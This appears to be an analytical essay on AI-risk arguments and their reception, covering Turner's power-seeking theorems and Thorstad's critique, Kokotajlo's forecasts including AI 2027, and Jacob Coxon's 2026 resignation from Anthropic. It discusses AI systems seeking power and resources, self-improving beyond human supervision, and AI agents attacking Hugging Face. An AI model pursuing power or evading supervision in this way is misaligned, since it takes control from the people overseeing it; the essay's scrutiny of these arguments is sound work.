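When Turner said he wished he had stopped his research on power-seeking sooner, one commenter asked why, since a better understanding of power-seeking seemed pretty useful. Turner answered that the work was more useful than nothing, but he couldn't imagine anyone later saying that alignment would have failed without it. In another discussion, a critic of Turner's theorems thought that an extension by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar came closer to the real question. The extension is about what a trained agent will do in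 situations where its training leaves several goals possible. The critic added that it still works by counting goals, so it has trouble if training favours some over others.

People kept discussing the paper after Turner's warning. Three years later, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, still uses it as his main example of a formal argument for power-seeking and notes that most later theorems build on it. But he cites the theorem to argue that it doesn't establish the danger. He distinguishes between power being useful for many goals, agents pursuing it, and agents pursuing it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. This objection would hold even if Turner had been right to treat reward as a goal.

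A total citation count would therefore be a poor test of whether Turner's reversal changed how papers use the theorem, since it would include critics like Thorstad. A better test would count the papers that use the theorem as evidence of risk and those that dispute it, before and after May 2023. The same count for the similar theorem that Benson-Tilsen and Soares published in 2015 would show whether interest in such results was changing anyway. There seems to be no such published comparison. Turner later added disclaimers to the paper, but people who know it only from summaries won't see them.

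### Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo

In August 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like* on LessWrong. In it, he predicted AI's development year by year from 2022, stopping before superhuman systems arrived. More than a year before ChatGPT, he expected popular chatbots and training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought AI would play the board game Diplomacy as well as experts in 2025, but Meta already had a strong AI player in 2022. He also expected propaganda and censorship to split the internet into ideological territories by 2026, which has happened much less than he imagined.

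Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected to lose equity that he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth, although OpenAI later dropped the condition. He had worried about AI long before he joined, so his departure was not a change of mind. His refusal was good evidence that he was sincere, but not that his predicted dates for AI development were right.

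A year later he published *AI 2027* with four co-authors.

| | *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) | *AI 2027* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean |
| Format | One long forum post | A website with changing charts, two endings and supporting research |
| Main claim | Steady progress up to 2026 | Superhuman AI during 2027, with human extinction in one ending |
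| Audience | Mostly forum readers | Also national newspapers and the US vice-president, JD Vance, who said he had read it |

We would expect this difference in reach if Kokotajlo's reputation mattered. By 2025, journalists could introduce him as a former OpenAI employee who had risked a fortune to speak and whose earlier forecasts had held up well. But Alexander brought his own large readership and wrote much of the final text, the website was easier to share, and a story in which everyone dies within a few years is more newsworthy than one about chatbots. ChatGPT had also made far more people interested in the subject. Kokotajlo's reputation, the text and public interest all changed together, so the comparison can't measure the effect of any one of them.

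The older essay is a slightly better comparison because its text stayed the same while its author became famous. But readers who discovered it in 2025 could check most of its forecasts, which readers in 2021 could not, so some of its later popularity may have come from its accuracy. In 2022, before Kokotajlo had left OpenAI or risked any money, forum users already ranked him among the people they deferred to most on timelines.

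It is too early to judge *AI 2027*'s central forecast. Its authors called 2027 their most likely year for superhuman AI, but most of them thought it would probably come later. In 2025, titotal, the user who had criticised weighted voting, published a long critique of the scenario's timeline models, and the authors accepted some of the corrections. Kokotajlo's success in forecasting chatbots is a reason to read his next scenario carefully, but it is weaker evidence about how fast AI could improve itself, because his 2021 essay ended before AI reached that stage.

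### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was hardly known outside the companies he worked for when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

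Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees had to stay for six before they owned any stock. He pointed out that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This is a good answer to people who think talk of extinction is a way of advertising AI. He may still have wanted attention, though he could hardly have counted on an audience of that size.

His posts contained little new argument. He warned that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and would "acquire real power and resources", which is close to what Omohundro predicted in 2008. He also said competition pushes companies to cut corners, a familiar worry in the field. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, so he was not exposing misconduct. On CNN, he said current models carried no risk of extinction, but he was afraid of a system that improves itself faster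 than people can supervise it.

Coxon added testimony that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press and expressed fear in private. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he also said he had heard colleagues at Anthropic call the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". Evan Hubinger publicly agreed that people there really believed AI could kill everyone. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

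Outsiders could not easily have known this, and it is useful evidence about what people at Anthropic believe. It is weaker evidence about AI itself, because colleagues who talk every day may share one set of reasons, as in an information cascade, and readers can't examine those reasons in Coxon's post. His testimony matters most to people who had assumed that the companies were less worried than they claimed.

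The Indian Express' *'Gambling with our lives'* reports that one user complained Coxon had used the attention to offer "zero solutions". That was too harsh, since he called for more coordination between companies and suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. But neither proposal was new, and a year earlier Yudkowsky and Soares had published a book with an equally alarming title that made a more detailed case for stopping AI development.

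If the argument was old and the author unknown, much of the attention probably came from his former employer's reputation. A warning from inside Anthropic was surprising because the company presents itself as unusually careful. The timing also drew attention, because AI agents had attacked Hugging Face less than two months earlier.

The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) describes the post as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from within the industry. Such a series is hard to interpret because researchers who leave for better pay, or because they find the safety rules excessive, don't usually make the news. An anonymous survey of everyone who left OpenAI and Anthropic in the past year would show how common Coxon's reasons are. Surveying those who stayed as well could test his claim that they are more frightened than they admit.
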